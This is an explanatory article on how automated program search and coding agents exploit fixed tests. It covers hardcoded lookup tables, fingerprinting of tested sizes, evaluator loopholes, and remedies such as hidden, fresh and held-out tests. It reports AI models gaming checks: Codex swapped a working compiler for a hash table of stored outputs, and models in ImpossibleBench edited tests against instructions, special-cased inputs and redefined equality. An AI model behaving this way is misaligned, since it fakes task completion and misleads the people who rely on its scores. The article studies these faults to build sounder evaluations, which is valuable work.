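# Hidden, held-out and freshly generated tests against hardcoded outputs in automated program search

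## How program search uses tests

Automated program search uses a loop that proposes many candidate programs, runs each one on tests, and builds further candidates on those that scored best. Researchers have used such loops to repair bugs, speed up code for graphics processors, schedule jobs in data centres and find new mathematical constructions. Nobody reads most of the candidates, so the search relies almost entirely on the tests to tell good programs from bad ones. When the tests are fixed, a program can score well by recognising the test inputs and returning the expected answers, without solving the underlying problem. Programmers call this hardcoding. Three common remedies are to hide the tests from whatever writes the programs, to generate new test inputs at every evaluation, and to judge the winner on tests that the search never used.

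### One round of the search

Every program search has a proposer, which writes candidate programs, and an evaluator, which is the code that runs each candidate on the tests and returns its score. The proposer may be a simple operator that makes random changes to code, a language model, or a coding agent (a language model that can edit files and run commands).

Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, used about the simplest loop possible to speed up programs for Apple's graphics processors. One round goes like this:

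1. The proposer, a language model, receives the task description, the best program so far (the incumbent) and the feedback from the previous round. It writes a revised program.
2. The evaluator compiles the revision, runs it on a fixed set of configurations, checks the outputs and measures the speed.
3. The evaluator turns these measurements into one number, the selection score. Gallego takes the geometric mean of the speeds, each as a fraction of what the hardware can sustain, and multiplies it by a correctness flag of 1 or 0 for every configuration. A single wrong configuration therefore brings the whole score to zero.
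4. If the new score is strictly higher than the incumbent's, the revision becomes the incumbent. Otherwise the loop drops it. Either way, compiler messages and the speed and correctness on each configuration go into the next prompt.

Larger systems maintain many programs at once. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that stores its programs in a database. For each new candidate, FunSearch draws two stored programs, favouring high scores and short code, and places them in a prompt that ends with the header of a third, empty function. A language model fills in the body. The evaluator runs the result on a set of inputs and discards it if it crashes, exceeds its limits or returns something invalid. Any other program enters the database with a combined score, such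 as the mean over the inputs. The database is divided into separate populations, or islands. Every four hours, the system clears the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each from a good program on a surviving island, so that one early success does not dominate the search.

AlphaEvolve, the successor to FunSearch, evolves whole files of code, whereas FunSearch evolved a single function. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) gives the search loop in six lines of pseudocode: draw a parent program and a few others as inspiration, build a prompt, ask the model for an edit, apply the edit, run the evaluator, and store the child with its results. The user supplies the evaluator. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a later account of AlphaEvolve's work on mathematical problems, describes the evaluator as deterministic code that runs a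 program and gives it a numerical score. Because the evaluator is deterministic, two programs with different scores must have behaved differently on the same tests. If a search draws random inputs for every evaluation, two programs may get different scores just because their inputs were different.

The number of rounds varies widely. FunSearch's results took on the order of a million samples from the language model, while AlphaEvolve needs thousands. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) collected 121 runs of 100 rounds each from four such systems. The best program of a run was typically only a few edits from the starting program, with a median of six on mathematical tasks and four on competitive programming tasks. Most candidates did not lead to the best program, but the evaluator still tested each one, so a fixed test set is used far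 more than the best program's short ancestry suggests.

### The main kinds of program search

Genetic programming evolves a pool of programs with handwritten operators that mutate one program or combine parts of two. Automated program repair starts with a faulty program that fails some tests in a suite, and searches for an edit that makes it pass them all. In FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and their open-source relatives, such as OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, a language model replaces the handwritten operators.

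Sampling and filtering does not use repeated rounds, so no candidate builds on an earlier one. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that generated up to millions of programs for each programming-contest problem and kept those that passed the example tests in the problem statement. This filter applied considerable selection pressure, removing about 99% of the samples. The system then grouped the remaining programs by their behaviour on further inputs and submitted at most ten.

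The most recent kind of program search uses coding agents that repeatedly revise their code against a test suite. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave agents a specification and a test suite and had them write systems ranging from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel. An outer loop decided which version the agent should work on next. One variant of the loop explored a tree of versions, another repeatedly revised a single version, and a third did the same but kept the version with the best test score.

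Coding agents and evolutionary systems such as AlphaEvolve are becoming more alike. By default, the evolutionary systems produce each candidate with a single request to a model that cannot execute code. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) replaces that request with a persistent agent, which runs its own experiments between formal evaluations. An agent with a command line can open any accessible test file and run the tests any number of times before the evaluator records a score.

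### Input, oracle and pass rule

If the task is to write a function that returns the *n*-th prime number, one test might check that the function returns 29 when *n* = 10.

The input is what the evaluator feeds to the program, here the number 10. Besides function arguments, Barr, Harman and colleagues count configuration settings, database contents and the state of a device as inputs in their survey *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, because all of these can change what a program does. In the search for fast graphics code, the input that matters is often a setting, such as the size of a grid.

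The oracle determines whether an output is right. For the prime function, it can be the stored answer 29 or a trusted reference program that computes the answer on demand. For many problems, it is a checker that needs no stored or computed answer. When AlphaEvolve looks for large graphs with a given property, the evaluator runs the candidate to build a graph, checks that the property holds and returns the graph's size as the score. Barr and colleagues sort oracles by their origin. Some come from a formal specification, and some derive from other material, such as an earlier version of the program. Others are implicit, such as the rule that a crash is wrong whatever the task. Where no automatic oracle exists, a person has to judge the output. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. Unsoundness is the greater danger in a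 search, because the search will keep any wrong program that the oracle accepts with a high score.

The pass rule sets how closely a program's output must match the expected output. Whole numbers usually have to match exactly, and the cryptographic tasks in Gallego's experiments require every bit to match. Floating-point results need a tolerance because they carry rounding errors. Programming contests add a time limit, so a correct but slow program fails. Many searches also reward passing programs for speed, packing density or some other quantity.

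However carefully someone writes these parts, passing a finite list of tests doesn't guarantee that a program is correct on inputs missing from the list. For example, a byte has 256 possible values, so there are 2²⁵⁶ functions that read one byte and answer yes or no. Twenty tests on different inputs fix twenty of the answers and leave 236 free, so 2²³⁶ functions, about 10⁷¹, pass every test, and only one of them is the intended function. In general, with *N* possible inputs, *k* possible outputs and *n* tests on different inputs, *k*ᴺ⁻ⁿ functions pass.

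The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra famously wrote that testing can reveal bugs but can never prove that there are none. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* recounts two exceptions he allowed in the same essay. If the set of inputs is finite, one can try them all, and even a partial test settles the behaviour on the inputs it covers. Trying every input is rarely practical, since a function of two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, which would take almost 600 years to test at a billion per second. A hardcoded program exploits the second exception, because it is correct on the tested inputs and possibly nowhere else.

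Programs that pass every test are often wrong in practice too, even without any deliberate shortcut. Li and colleagues checked such programs by hand for existing collections of programming problems. They found that 30% were wrong in a collection with about eight tests per problem, and 60% in another with about 21. For their own collection, they made new inputs by altering old ones, and kept an input only if 30 correct solutions gave the same output on it. They also dropped problems that still had too few tests. With about 200 tests per problem, the share of passing programs that were wrong fell from 62% to 4%.

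### Hardcoding

Hardcoding means producing the expected outputs for known test inputs without computing them by a general method. If the search tests the prime function on *n* = 5, 10 and 100, the following program earns a perfect score:

```python
def nth_prime(n):
    answers = {5: 11, 10: 29, 100: 541}
    if n in answers: return answers[n]
    return 2
```

The hardcoded program is right for the three tested values and for *n* = 1, and wrong for every other *n*, but it gets the same score as a real solution. If the score also rewards speed, the hardcoded program will score higher, because looking up an answer takes less time than finding the hundredth prime.

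A program may reasonably store its answers in a table if the table covers every input it will ever get. A function that returns the number of days in a month, for example, can store all twelve. The table is a fault when it covers only the tested cases and the program guesses the rest. Real examples are often less obvious. A program may actually compute its answers but contain a branch for the exact sizes used in testing, with a fast path for those sizes and a slow or faulty one for all others. Gallego uses the term "fingerprinting" for this kind of behaviour, which depends on whether the program is running on a tested configuration.

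Terminology varies between fields. *Barbarians at the Gate* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which applies program search to problems in computer systems, classes hardcoded solutions as "overfitting" and reserves "reward hacking" for programs that exploit a loophole in the evaluator, for instance by skipping one of its stages. Zhao and colleagues use "reward hacking" for both. The narrower usage is more useful in practice because the two faults need different fixes. New test inputs expose a stored table of answers, but they don't stop a program from bypassing the evaluator.

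### Four ways to use a test

The benefit of hardcoding outputs depends on whether the proposer can read a test, whether the test's result affects which programs survive, and how many times the search reuses the same inputs.

| Test regime | Who can read the inputs | Does the result steer the search? | How often the same inputs recur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | The proposer and the evaluator | Yes | At every evaluation |
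| Hidden, but used for selection | The evaluator only | Yes | At every evaluation |
| Fresh at each evaluation | Nobody in advance, though the proposer may know how the generator works | Yes | Once, or once for a group of candidates under comparison |
| Held out until the end | Whoever runs the final test | No | Once per search, on its final program |

Zhao and colleagues gave their agents visible tests. FunSearch makes it easy to select programs using test inputs that are hidden from the model, because its prompt includes earlier versions of the function being evolved but leaves out the functions that come before them in the program.

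AlphaEvolve has used different kinds of tests for different tasks. When it optimised compiler-generated code for attention, a central computation in language models, the evaluator compared every proposed change with the original code on randomised inputs. For a rule that divides large matrix multiplications into blocks, Novikov and colleagues collected matrix shapes from real use. They used half of the shapes to guide the search and held out the other half to test whether the finished rule worked more generally.

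Romera-Paredes and colleagues evolved a rule for packing items into bins using a generated training set of packing problems, then tested the rule on four standard collections held out from the search. If every candidate is run on the same training problems, those problems are not fresh, even if they were randomly generated, and a program can in principle adapt to their peculiarities.

Readers most easily confuse hidden tests with held-out tests, since authors often use the words interchangeably. Zhao and colleagues describe their held-out suite as "hidden from the agent", but more importantly, its results never reached the search. Li and colleagues use "hidden tests" for those used to judge the final submissions, and reserve "held-out" for whole problems that were not in the model's training data. Pelleriti and colleagues write of public scores and a private test set. If a different result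 on a test could have changed which program the search returned, the test was not held out, however well it was hidden.

A test can be hidden from the proposer but still count towards selection. Each time a candidate wins or loses on such a test, the result reveals a little information, and over thousands of rounds the search can adapt to inputs that the proposer never read. A held-out test can also be readable. In three of Gallego's tasks, the written specification named the held-out configuration by mistake, so the proposer could prepare for a test whose result it never received.

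Even a final test may involve some selection. The contest metric in Li and colleagues counts a problem as solved if any of ten submissions passes the hidden tests, so a system gets ten tries at them. They capped the number because a system with unlimited submissions could use the tests themselves to find its answer. Researchers also use held-out tests for selection, though less obviously, when they run a search several times, compare the winners on those tests and publish the best one.

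## How a fixed test set selects programs that recognise it

The selection score depends only on how a program behaves on the test inputs, not on the method it uses to produce its outputs. On a fixed test set, a program that recognises the inputs can therefore outscore one that attempts to solve the problem but makes mistakes.

### Why selection alone is enough

A program that recognises *m* of the inputs in a fixed set of *n* tests and returns stored answers for them scores at least *m*/*n*, however hard the problem is. A general program, which tries to compute every answer by the same method, usually scores lower as the problem gets harder. If the general program passes 53 of 100 tests, a program with 54 stored answers beats it, even if that program is wrong on every other possible input. Stored answers therefore have the greatest advantage on hard problems, where general programs still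 fail many tests.

Special cases also suit a search that improves a program step by step. Suppose a general program fails three tests. A better method might fix all three, but it changes code that other inputs use, so it may break tests that used to pass, in which case the search drops it. A branch that checks for one failing input and returns its stored answer fixes that test and leaves every other output unchanged. Each such branch raises the pass rate on a set of *n* tests by 1/*n*, so a loop that accepts every improvement will accept all of them. The final program passes the whole test set but is no better than before on any other input.

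Programs that recognise the test inputs can be rare among proposals and still be common among the programs that searches select. If one proposal in 100 recognises the inputs, a person who asks for a single program has a 1% chance of getting one that does. A search with 100 independent proposals has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63% chance of producing at least one, and with 500 the chance exceeds 99%. Once such a program has the top score, a search that keeps its best candidate will keep it, and later candidates may build on it.

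A search can select programs that recognise the test set even when the proposer has no intentions, as with a random mutation operator. The search compares only scores, so it treats a deliberate trick, a misunderstanding of the task and a lucky mutation alike if they score the same. In Gallego's experiments with graphics code, no prompt asked the models to exploit the tests, yet many of the winning programs contained branches for the tested configurations. Intentions can still affect how often a proposer produces such programs.

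### The C compiler that looked up its answers

The clearest example comes from Zhao and colleagues. One of their tasks was to write a compiler that translates C source code into assembly. The agent could read 46 tests, and the researchers held out another 299.

In one run, OpenAI's coding agent Codex wrote the code, and AIDE, the search method that explores a tree of versions, chose which version to build on. An early version was a real 7,900-line compiler that passed about half of the visible tests.

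Codex later took a different approach. It ran the visible test programs through GCC, a standard C compiler already installed on the machine, and recorded the output each one should produce. It then stored these outputs in a 2,900-line hash table, which finds each output using a short code computed from the test program's source text. Given a C file, the new "compiler" hashes the text, looks up the stored output and emits assembly code that prints it. It has no parser or code generator, so it cannot translate C.

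| Version | Length | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real compiler | 7,900 lines | 53% | 43% |
| Hash table | 2,900 lines | 97% | 0% |

AIDE selected the hash table over a more useful program it had already found. The table led by 44 percentage points on the only score available to the search but trailed by 43 on the held-out tests.

Withholding the expected outputs would not have prevented this, because an agent with the test inputs and a trusted compiler can work out the outputs itself. A larger fixed set would also have given little protection. Codex did not have to solve the tests one by one, so it could have handled ten times as many with the same method and a longer table.

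Deliberate exploits like this one were rare in the programs that Zhao and colleagues inspected, but large gaps between visible and held-out results were common. Across AIDE runs on the compiler task, the gap ranged from 0 to 99 percentage points with a median of 55, and the gaps of zero came from compilers that did not work. Large gaps more often came from code that handled each feature separately. In one database program, the code for joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups shared no record of which columns existed. The program passed every visible test, because those tests tried one feature at a time, but only 35% of the held-out tests, which combined features. The search favoured it because it scored as well on the visible tests as a working database would. It did not recognise any test input, so a wide gap alone is not evidence of hardcoding.

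### From stored answers to subtle tuning

Programs can depend on a fixed test set in several ways. The easiest to spot is a lookup table that replaces the whole computation, because anyone who opens the file will see a long list of constants.

A branch on a known input is harder to notice because the rest of the program is real. Suppose someone added a stored output to the 7,900-line compiler for each visible test it failed. The result would pass all the visible tests and still pass 43% of the held-out ones. It would look like a mediocre but real compiler, with the special cases scattered among thousands of lines of ordinary code. Legitimate programs also have special cases, for instance for empty input, so a branch alone is weak evidence of hardcoding.

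A branch on a known size or parameter applies to every input that shares it. The program doesn't need to identify the test, because the evaluator passes it the size or parameter as an argument. One kernel (a small program that runs on a graphics processor) in Gallego's experiments computed three-dimensional Fourier transforms, and the search tested it on grids with 32, 64 and 128 points along each edge. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote a version that chose its method according to the grid size, with a slow fallback for other sizes. This version gave correct answers both on the tested grids and on a grid with 256 points per edge. It ran almost three times as fast as the starting program on the tested grids, but at less than a quarter of the starting program's speed on the larger one.

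Other programs skip work that is unnecessary for the tested values. The simplest example is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If no test contains a negative number, a program can return its input unchanged and still pass. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a less obvious case among kernels that language models had written for a public collection of problems. The task was to scale 32 vectors to length 1, join them into one long vector and scale that to length 1. Joining 32 vectors of length 1 gives a vector of length √32, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote a kernel that divides by √32 without measuring the length. The kernel passed every test, but it fails when one of the original vectors is zero or very close to it, because such a vector cannot be scaled to length 1.

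Sometimes only the speed depends on the tested values. Another task in the same collection asks for the running product of 32,768 numbers, and the standard test draws them at random between 0 and 1. The product becomes too small for the number format within about 150 multiplications and rounds to zero. A GPT-5.5 kernel filled the output with zeros in advance and stopped multiplying at that point, which made it 4.3 times as fast as the standard implementation. Zhang and colleagues class this as a hack. The case for calling it one is weaker than for the √32 shortcut, because zero times any finite number is zero, so the output is wrong only if an infinite or undefined value comes later in the list. But the speed-up would disappear on numbers close to 1, whose product may never reach zero.

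The subtlest form is tuning to the statistics of the test data. The program is correct everywhere and its code does not mention any tested value or size, so searching the code for suspicious constants would not reveal the problem. One of Gallego's cryptographic tasks involves adding points to numbered buckets. The search used uniformly random data, which spreads the additions evenly over the buckets, and two models produced kernels about seven and eight times as fast as the original. On data that sent about 38% of the additions to a single bucket, the additions had to queue, and the speed-ups shrank to 2% and 18%.

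### What program repair showed in 2015

Researchers in automated program repair met this problem years before language models could write useful patches. Their best-known tool, GenProg, randomly deletes or copies statements within a faulty program. It scores each variant by the tests it passes, recombines the better ones and stops when a variant passes every test. GenProg cannot read a test or form a plan, so its results show the effect of selection without an intelligent proposer. Most early evaluations judged the patches by the same tests used to guide the search.

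In 2015, Smith, Barr and colleagues used separate tests for the two purposes in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*. They collected 998 faulty versions of six small programs that students had submitted in an introductory C course. Each assignment had two independent test suites. The instructor wrote one from the assignment's requirements. The researchers generated the other with a tool that analyses the possible paths through a program, and added tests by hand where necessary until the suite exercised every branch of a reference solution.

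GenProg and TrpAutoRepair, a simpler tool that tries random single edits, were both run on the 778 versions that passed some of the instructor's tests and failed others. Each tool received a quarter, half, three quarters or all of those tests and made 20 attempts per version in each case, or 62,240 in total. GenProg found a patch that passed all the tests it was given in 26% of attempts, and TrpAutoRepair in 31%. The median patch from either tool passed only 75% of the independent tests. If a program already passed most of its tests, both tools were more likely to break its behaviour on the independent tests than to improve it. Patches made with more of the instructor's tests did better.

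One of the assignments, a function that returns the median of three numbers, shows how this happens. A student's version failed to return anything when the third number was the median and the first was larger than the second. GenProg, guided this time by the generated suite, added this rule:

```c
if (n2 < n1) return n3;
```

The rule is wrong for many inputs. For 6, 2 and 8, it returns 8 instead of 6. The patched program still passed all six generated tests, because the second number was smaller than the first in only one of them (2, 0 and 1), where the third number is the median. On the instructor's seven tests, the patch lowered the program's score from six passes to five. With a different random seed, GenProg found a patch that returns the third number only after ruling out the other two. This patch is correct for every input. Smith and colleagues object to its equality checks, but the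 checks are harmless because if two of the three numbers are equal, that number is the median. Both patches passed all six generated tests, so the search could not use their scores to favour the correct one.

The students learned how many tests their submitted code passed but never saw the tests themselves. Their final versions often failed independent tests too, and the researchers found no statistically significant difference in quality between the students' fixes and the tools' patches. This doesn't prove that the students fitted their code to the grading system, because an incomplete fix can also fail new tests. Of two proposed remedies for the tools, removing unnecessary edits from GenProg's patches made no difference, and taking a majority vote among several patches for the same fault barely helped.

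In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015), Qi, Long and colleagues examined GenProg's patches for large programs, including the PHP interpreter and libtiff, an image file library. Earlier work had reported that GenProg fixed 55 of 105 defects. When Qi and colleagues reran the 414 published patches, only 110 gave correct outputs even on the tests that had guided the search.

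The other 304 had passed because of errors in the evaluator. Of the 78 test scripts for libtiff, 73 checked only that the program ended without reporting an error, not whether its output was correct. For PHP, the evaluator used the patched interpreter to run the test script itself, so a patch that crashed the script could count as a success. This was reward hacking in the narrower sense of the term, and the search found the loopholes through random edits, without any information about the evaluator.

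Among the 110 patches that did pass their tests, five were correct, and these covered only two of the 105 defects. In effect, 104 of the 110 deleted functionality. Often only one test exercised a faulty feature, so removing the feature turned a failure into a pass. In libtiff, one safety check sometimes raised a false alarm. A test covered the false alarm, but none covered a real problem that the check should catch. GenProg's patches removed the check and reopened a known security hole.

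The researchers built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality, to see how much the more elaborate search contributed. It deletes code, forces a branch to go one way or makes a function return early. Kali found patches that passed every test for 27 defects and correct patches for three, compared with 18 and two for GenProg.

Better tests exposed the bad patches but did not lead to good ones. The researchers repaired the evaluator, added tests that caught the known wrong patches and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches that passed, all of them wrong. After the researchers added two more tests, it produced none. One likely reason is that GenProg could rarely build a correct patch. A later repair system's search space contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, and only three of those patches were in GenProg's search space.

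In 2018, Le, Thung and colleagues reported that patches also overfit their tests when repair tools use semantic analysis of the program instead of trying random edits as GenProg does.

### When specialisation is legitimate

Many people want specialised programs because they are often faster than general ones. Like a table of stored answers, a specialised program should be judged by whether it covers every input it will receive in use. Researchers disagree about particular cases largely because they have different uses in mind.

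Zhang and colleagues accept kernels written for a single tensor shape, meaning fixed dimensions for the arrays of numbers the kernel processes. Their hidden tests change the values in the arrays but never the shape. To defend this, they cite a GPT-5.5 kernel that handles exactly 64 channels of data in a loop. Because 64 is written into the code, the compiler can write out all 64 steps in advance and keep the intermediate results in the processor's fastest memory. The kernel runs 2.2 times as fast as the standard implementation, and much of that gain would disappear if the number could vary. Zhang and colleagues argue that testing other shapes would measure how well a kernel handles new shapes, whereas they want to measure how well the model optimises. The argument fits neural networks well, since the number of channels in a trained network does not normally change.

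Two language models that Zhang and colleagues used as judges nevertheless classed this kernel as a hack. It silently ignores any channels beyond 64. The judges also flagged an image-recognition kernel whose loops stop at 128, the width used in the test, although the reference program's default is 512. The researchers overruled them both times, but their own instructions had asked the judges to consider whether a kernel was correct for arbitrary inputs and not just for the tested shapes. The judges were therefore applying a stricter standard than the researchers did. Their objection also has some practical merit, since a single line of code that rejects any other width would prevent silent errors.

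Gallego counts a branch on a tested size as gaming when only the tested case is tuned. Unlike the tasks of Zhang and colleagues, Gallego's require general code that reads its parameters at run time. For one cryptographic task, the specification also forbade building the parameters into the program as constants. The winning kernel from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 met the wording of this rule. It read the parameter at run time, checked whether it was 2, the only value in the search's tests, and used a fast method if so. The kernel was eight times as fast as the original on the tested value and 10% slower on the held-out configuration.

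Gallego accepts separate code for separate cases if all the cases get the same care. In a hashing task, the same model wrote a version for each of the three sizes named in the specification and tuned all three equally. The gain carried over to the held-out size, and Gallego treated it as genuine. The objection to the other kernel depends on the request for general code, since the kernel would suit someone who only ever needed the value 2.

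In *VULCAN*, Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2027) deliberately search for specialised rules for managing computer systems, such as which item to remove from a full cache (a small, fast store for data that a program may need again). They first ran 17 existing caching rules on 106 recorded workloads, each from a different customer. No rule was the best on even half of them, and the leading rules changed with cache size. Searching for one rule to suit everybody therefore gives up performance that a rule for a particular workload could achieve.

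The researchers ran a separate search for each of 32 cases, combining eight workloads with two cache sizes and two ways of treating object sizes. Each search scored candidate rules on the first million requests of a workload, and the researchers then tested the winner on the whole recording. The winners beat all nine established rules in two cases and ranked among the top three in 13. On one Twitter workload, the requested item was missing from the cache 35% of the time with the winning rule, compared with 73% for SIEVE, a strong general rule.

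A rule that suits Twitter's traffic is useful to Twitter, provided that it also works on future requests. The cache experiment only partly tests this, because the whole recording includes the million requests used in the search. Dwivedula and colleagues separated the search and test data more clearly in a second experiment, on deciding which data to keep in a computer's fast memory. They searched for a rule using a single application on simulated hardware, then tried it on real hardware with other applications. It beat a strong hand-designed rule by 14% on the application used in the search and matched it on the rest. However, specialising on a graph-analysis program produced a rule that was 4% worse than the hand-designed one on that same program.

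## Hiding the tests from the program's author

The most direct remedy for hardcoding is to hide the tests from the proposer, because it cannot copy an answer from a test it cannot read. The evaluator still runs every candidate on the tests and uses the results for selection. However, what a proposer can still hardcode depends on which parts of a test it knows.

### What an evaluator can hide

Hiding a test's expected output prevents hardcoding only when the output is hard to get without writing a general program. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks. An agent has to extend a small scripting language so that `"abcdef"[::2]`, which asks for every second letter, returns "ace". An agent that reads the test can return "ace" for this one expression without building the feature. Hiding only the answer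 would not help, since the agent could work it out from the task description, much as Codex got its compiler's stored outputs from GCC.

Hiding the inputs gives more protection, because a proposer without access to the evaluator's test expressions cannot store answers for them, even if it could easily compute each one. The program receives every input when it runs, but its lookup table is already fixed by then. The evaluator must also keep inputs from reaching the proposer afterwards, for example in an error message that quotes the failing case.

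A task description can reveal too much even when the test inputs are hidden. If it mentions that the tests use grids of 32, 64 and 128 points, a proposer can write a fast path for those sizes without seeing any of the grids. Leaving the sizes out makes this kind of fingerprinting harder, and Gallego ran an experiment that removed the held-out configuration from the task text. But when the user needs a program for particular sizes, leaving them out forces the proposer to guess what to optimise.

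Some evaluators produce their inputs with a generator. A proposer with access to the generator's code can use the range and distribution of the inputs, for example that every number lies between 0 and 1, to write programs that skip work those inputs never require. If it also has the random seed, the number that determines the generator's random choices, it can reproduce the inputs exactly and build a lookup table of their outputs. Hiding the seed prevents the lookup table, but the proposer can still tune programs to the input distribution.

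The scoring code contains the tolerances, the time limits and often the tested sizes. Hiding it makes loopholes in the evaluator harder to find, although GenProg found some without access to it. Houlamy and colleagues argue that a well-designed evaluator should not depend on keeping its scoring code secret. Their system, SplitBench, runs the agent's program in one environment and keeps the expected answers with a trusted grader outside it. The grader sends inputs to the program and compares the outputs with the expected answers. Only the hidden test data and a random seed have to stay secret.

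Houlamy and colleagues tested the design by converting 180 tasks from two existing benchmarks and having agents attack them. The agents could read all the grading code but not the expected answers. SplitBench rejected 75% of the completed attempts. None of the others exploited a flaw in SplitBench itself, and most passed because the original tests were weak. Good tests are still necessary because hiding the answers does not fix a test that accepts wrong programs.

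### The test-access experiment in ImpossibleBench

Measuring how much concealment helps is normally laborious, because someone has to read each passing program to check for shortcuts. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this by altering the tests of ordinary programming tasks to contradict the written description, and instructing models to follow the description if the two disagree. A program that follows the description will fail the tests, so a pass indicates a shortcut.

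Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 altered the tests in two ways. A "one-off" change replaces one expected output, so that a test that required *f*(2) = 4 now requires *f*(2) = 5. A "conflicting" change keeps the original test and adds the wrong one, so that *f*(2) has to equal both 4 and 5. The tasks were 103 programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 bugs in real Python projects from SWE-bench Verified, each with both kinds of change.

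For the bug-fixing tasks, the researchers ran the altered tests on the original human fix and on the unrepaired code. If either passed, the task was not impossible, so they removed it. This eliminated 8.8% of the one-off versions and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. They did not check the contest problems this way because they had no standard solutions for them.

The experiments covered eight models in use in 2025: OpenAI's GPT-5, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 3.7, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder. In the standard setup, a model could read and edit the tests, although its instructions forbade editing. It could submit up to ten times, with feedback on which tests had failed. GPT-5 passed 76% of the impossible tasks with one-off bugs, Sonnet 3.7 70%, Opus 4.1 54%, Sonnet 4 48% and o3 39%. GPT-5 passed 54% of the tasks with conflicting bugs. The models took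 far fewer shortcuts on the contest problems, where GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the one-off versions.

Many of the models edited the tests. Others added a special case for the tested input, counted calls so that the same input could give different outputs, or redefined what "equal" means. In one task with conflicting tests, an error code had to equal two different strings. *ImpossibleBench* reports that GPT-5 failed five times with a correct solution, then wrapped the error code in an object that counts as equal to any string.

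Zhong and colleagues then compared three levels of access on the bug-fixing tasks:

- With full access, the model could read and edit the tests.
- With read-only access, it could read them, but the researchers restored any edited tests before scoring.
- With hidden tests, it could do neither.

Hiding the tests reduced successful shortcuts to near zero, but it also lowered the models' performance on the original, solvable tasks. Read-only access to the tests restored that performance and made editing them useless, but the models could still add special cases or redefine equality.

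How much read-only access helps therefore depends on how the model cheats. On the conflicting bugs, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their passes, so read-only access blocks most of their shortcuts. GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four methods in more than 14% of their passes. On the one-off bugs, the OpenAI models mostly used special cases. Read-only access protects well against tampering but poorly against hardcoding, because a model only needs to read the tests to hardcode their expected outputs.

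The near-zero result is unsurprising, because a hidden test in an impossible task is hard to pass by any means. A model that cannot see a test demanding *f*(2) = 5 has no reason to return 5 when the description asks for 4, so even a model trying to cheat would nearly always fail. In ordinary tasks, the hidden tests agree with the description, so a proposer can guess likely inputs and hardcode outputs for them. The experiment confirms that models cannot exploit information they don't have, but it doesn't measure how often they would hardcode against hidden tests they could partly predict.

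The few remaining passes are not clear evidence of cheating either. Zhong and colleagues note in a footnote that most seem to come from solutions made general enough to handle unexpected tests. For example, a legitimate program that accepts both the old and new names of a setting might pass an altered test that uses the old one. The researchers had excluded only the altered tests that the original fix or the unrepaired code could pass, so a different fix might pass some of the rest.

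They also tried two remedies that kept the tests visible. On the conflicting contest problems, a strict prompt that told the model to stop and explain any faulty test cut GPT-5's passes from 92% to 1%, but left o3 at 33%. On the conflicting bugs, a strict prompt reduced GPT-5's passes only from 66% to 54%. Letting the models stop and ask for human help worked better on the bugs, lowering GPT-5 from 54% to 9% and o3 from 49% to 12%, although it made much less difference to Opus 4.1.

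Both remedies depend on the proposer's cooperation, which makes them weaker in a program search. A random mutation operator cannot follow instructions, and although a language model can, the search will keep a proposal that passes a faulty test with a special case over one in which the model stops to report the fault.

### Why hiding tests costs honest performance

Tests often contain requirements that are missing from the task description. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis et al., 2026) examined records of agents working on several benchmarks. In SWE-bench Verified, it found reasonable fixes that solved the described bug but failed because the hidden tests required a particular directory name, or some behaviour that a reader could not infer from the description. In CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce the results of scientific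 papers, the grader marked "light blue" wrong because the stored answer was "blue". An honest agent that could read the tests would have avoided these failures.

Open tests also help with debugging, because an agent that sees which case failed, and with what output, can find its mistake much faster than one that knows only that its program is wrong. The agent can also use this information to add a special case for the failing test. In the experiments of Zhong and colleagues, allowing several submissions with feedback raised average performance on the original bugs from 80% to 83% and the pass rate on the conflicting versions from 33% to 38%.

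The drop in performance may overstate the harm from hiding the tests, because some of the passes with open tests came from shortcuts. Zhong and colleagues used language models to look for shortcuts in successful runs on the original tasks, and read some of the flagged runs themselves. Most of the runs they read did contain shortcuts, including edited tests and special cases. Hiding the tests removes these passes along with legitimate ones, and the published comparison does not separate the two.

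Many failures of honest programs on hidden tests are avoidable. The task setter can state the required names, formats, tolerances and error messages in the description, add a few worked examples, and hide only the inputs that determine the score. Programming contests have long done this, and a contestant gains nothing by hardcoding the examples if they carry no points. Writing a complete description takes work, though, and the author of a test may not notice which of its requirements are missing from the description.

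### How hidden tests become known

SWE-bench was designed with hidden tests. As OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains, the model receives a bug report and the project's code from before the fix, but not the tests. But the bugs come from public projects whose maintainers fixed them long ago, so the fixes and their tests are on the internet, and copies may also remain in the project's version history.

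A leak can expose the tests or a finished solution. A program built from leaked test answers may be useless on any other input. A copied solution usually works, so it may satisfy someone who only wants a working program. But copying is a serious problem for benchmarks, which are supposed to measure whether the model could have written the solution itself.

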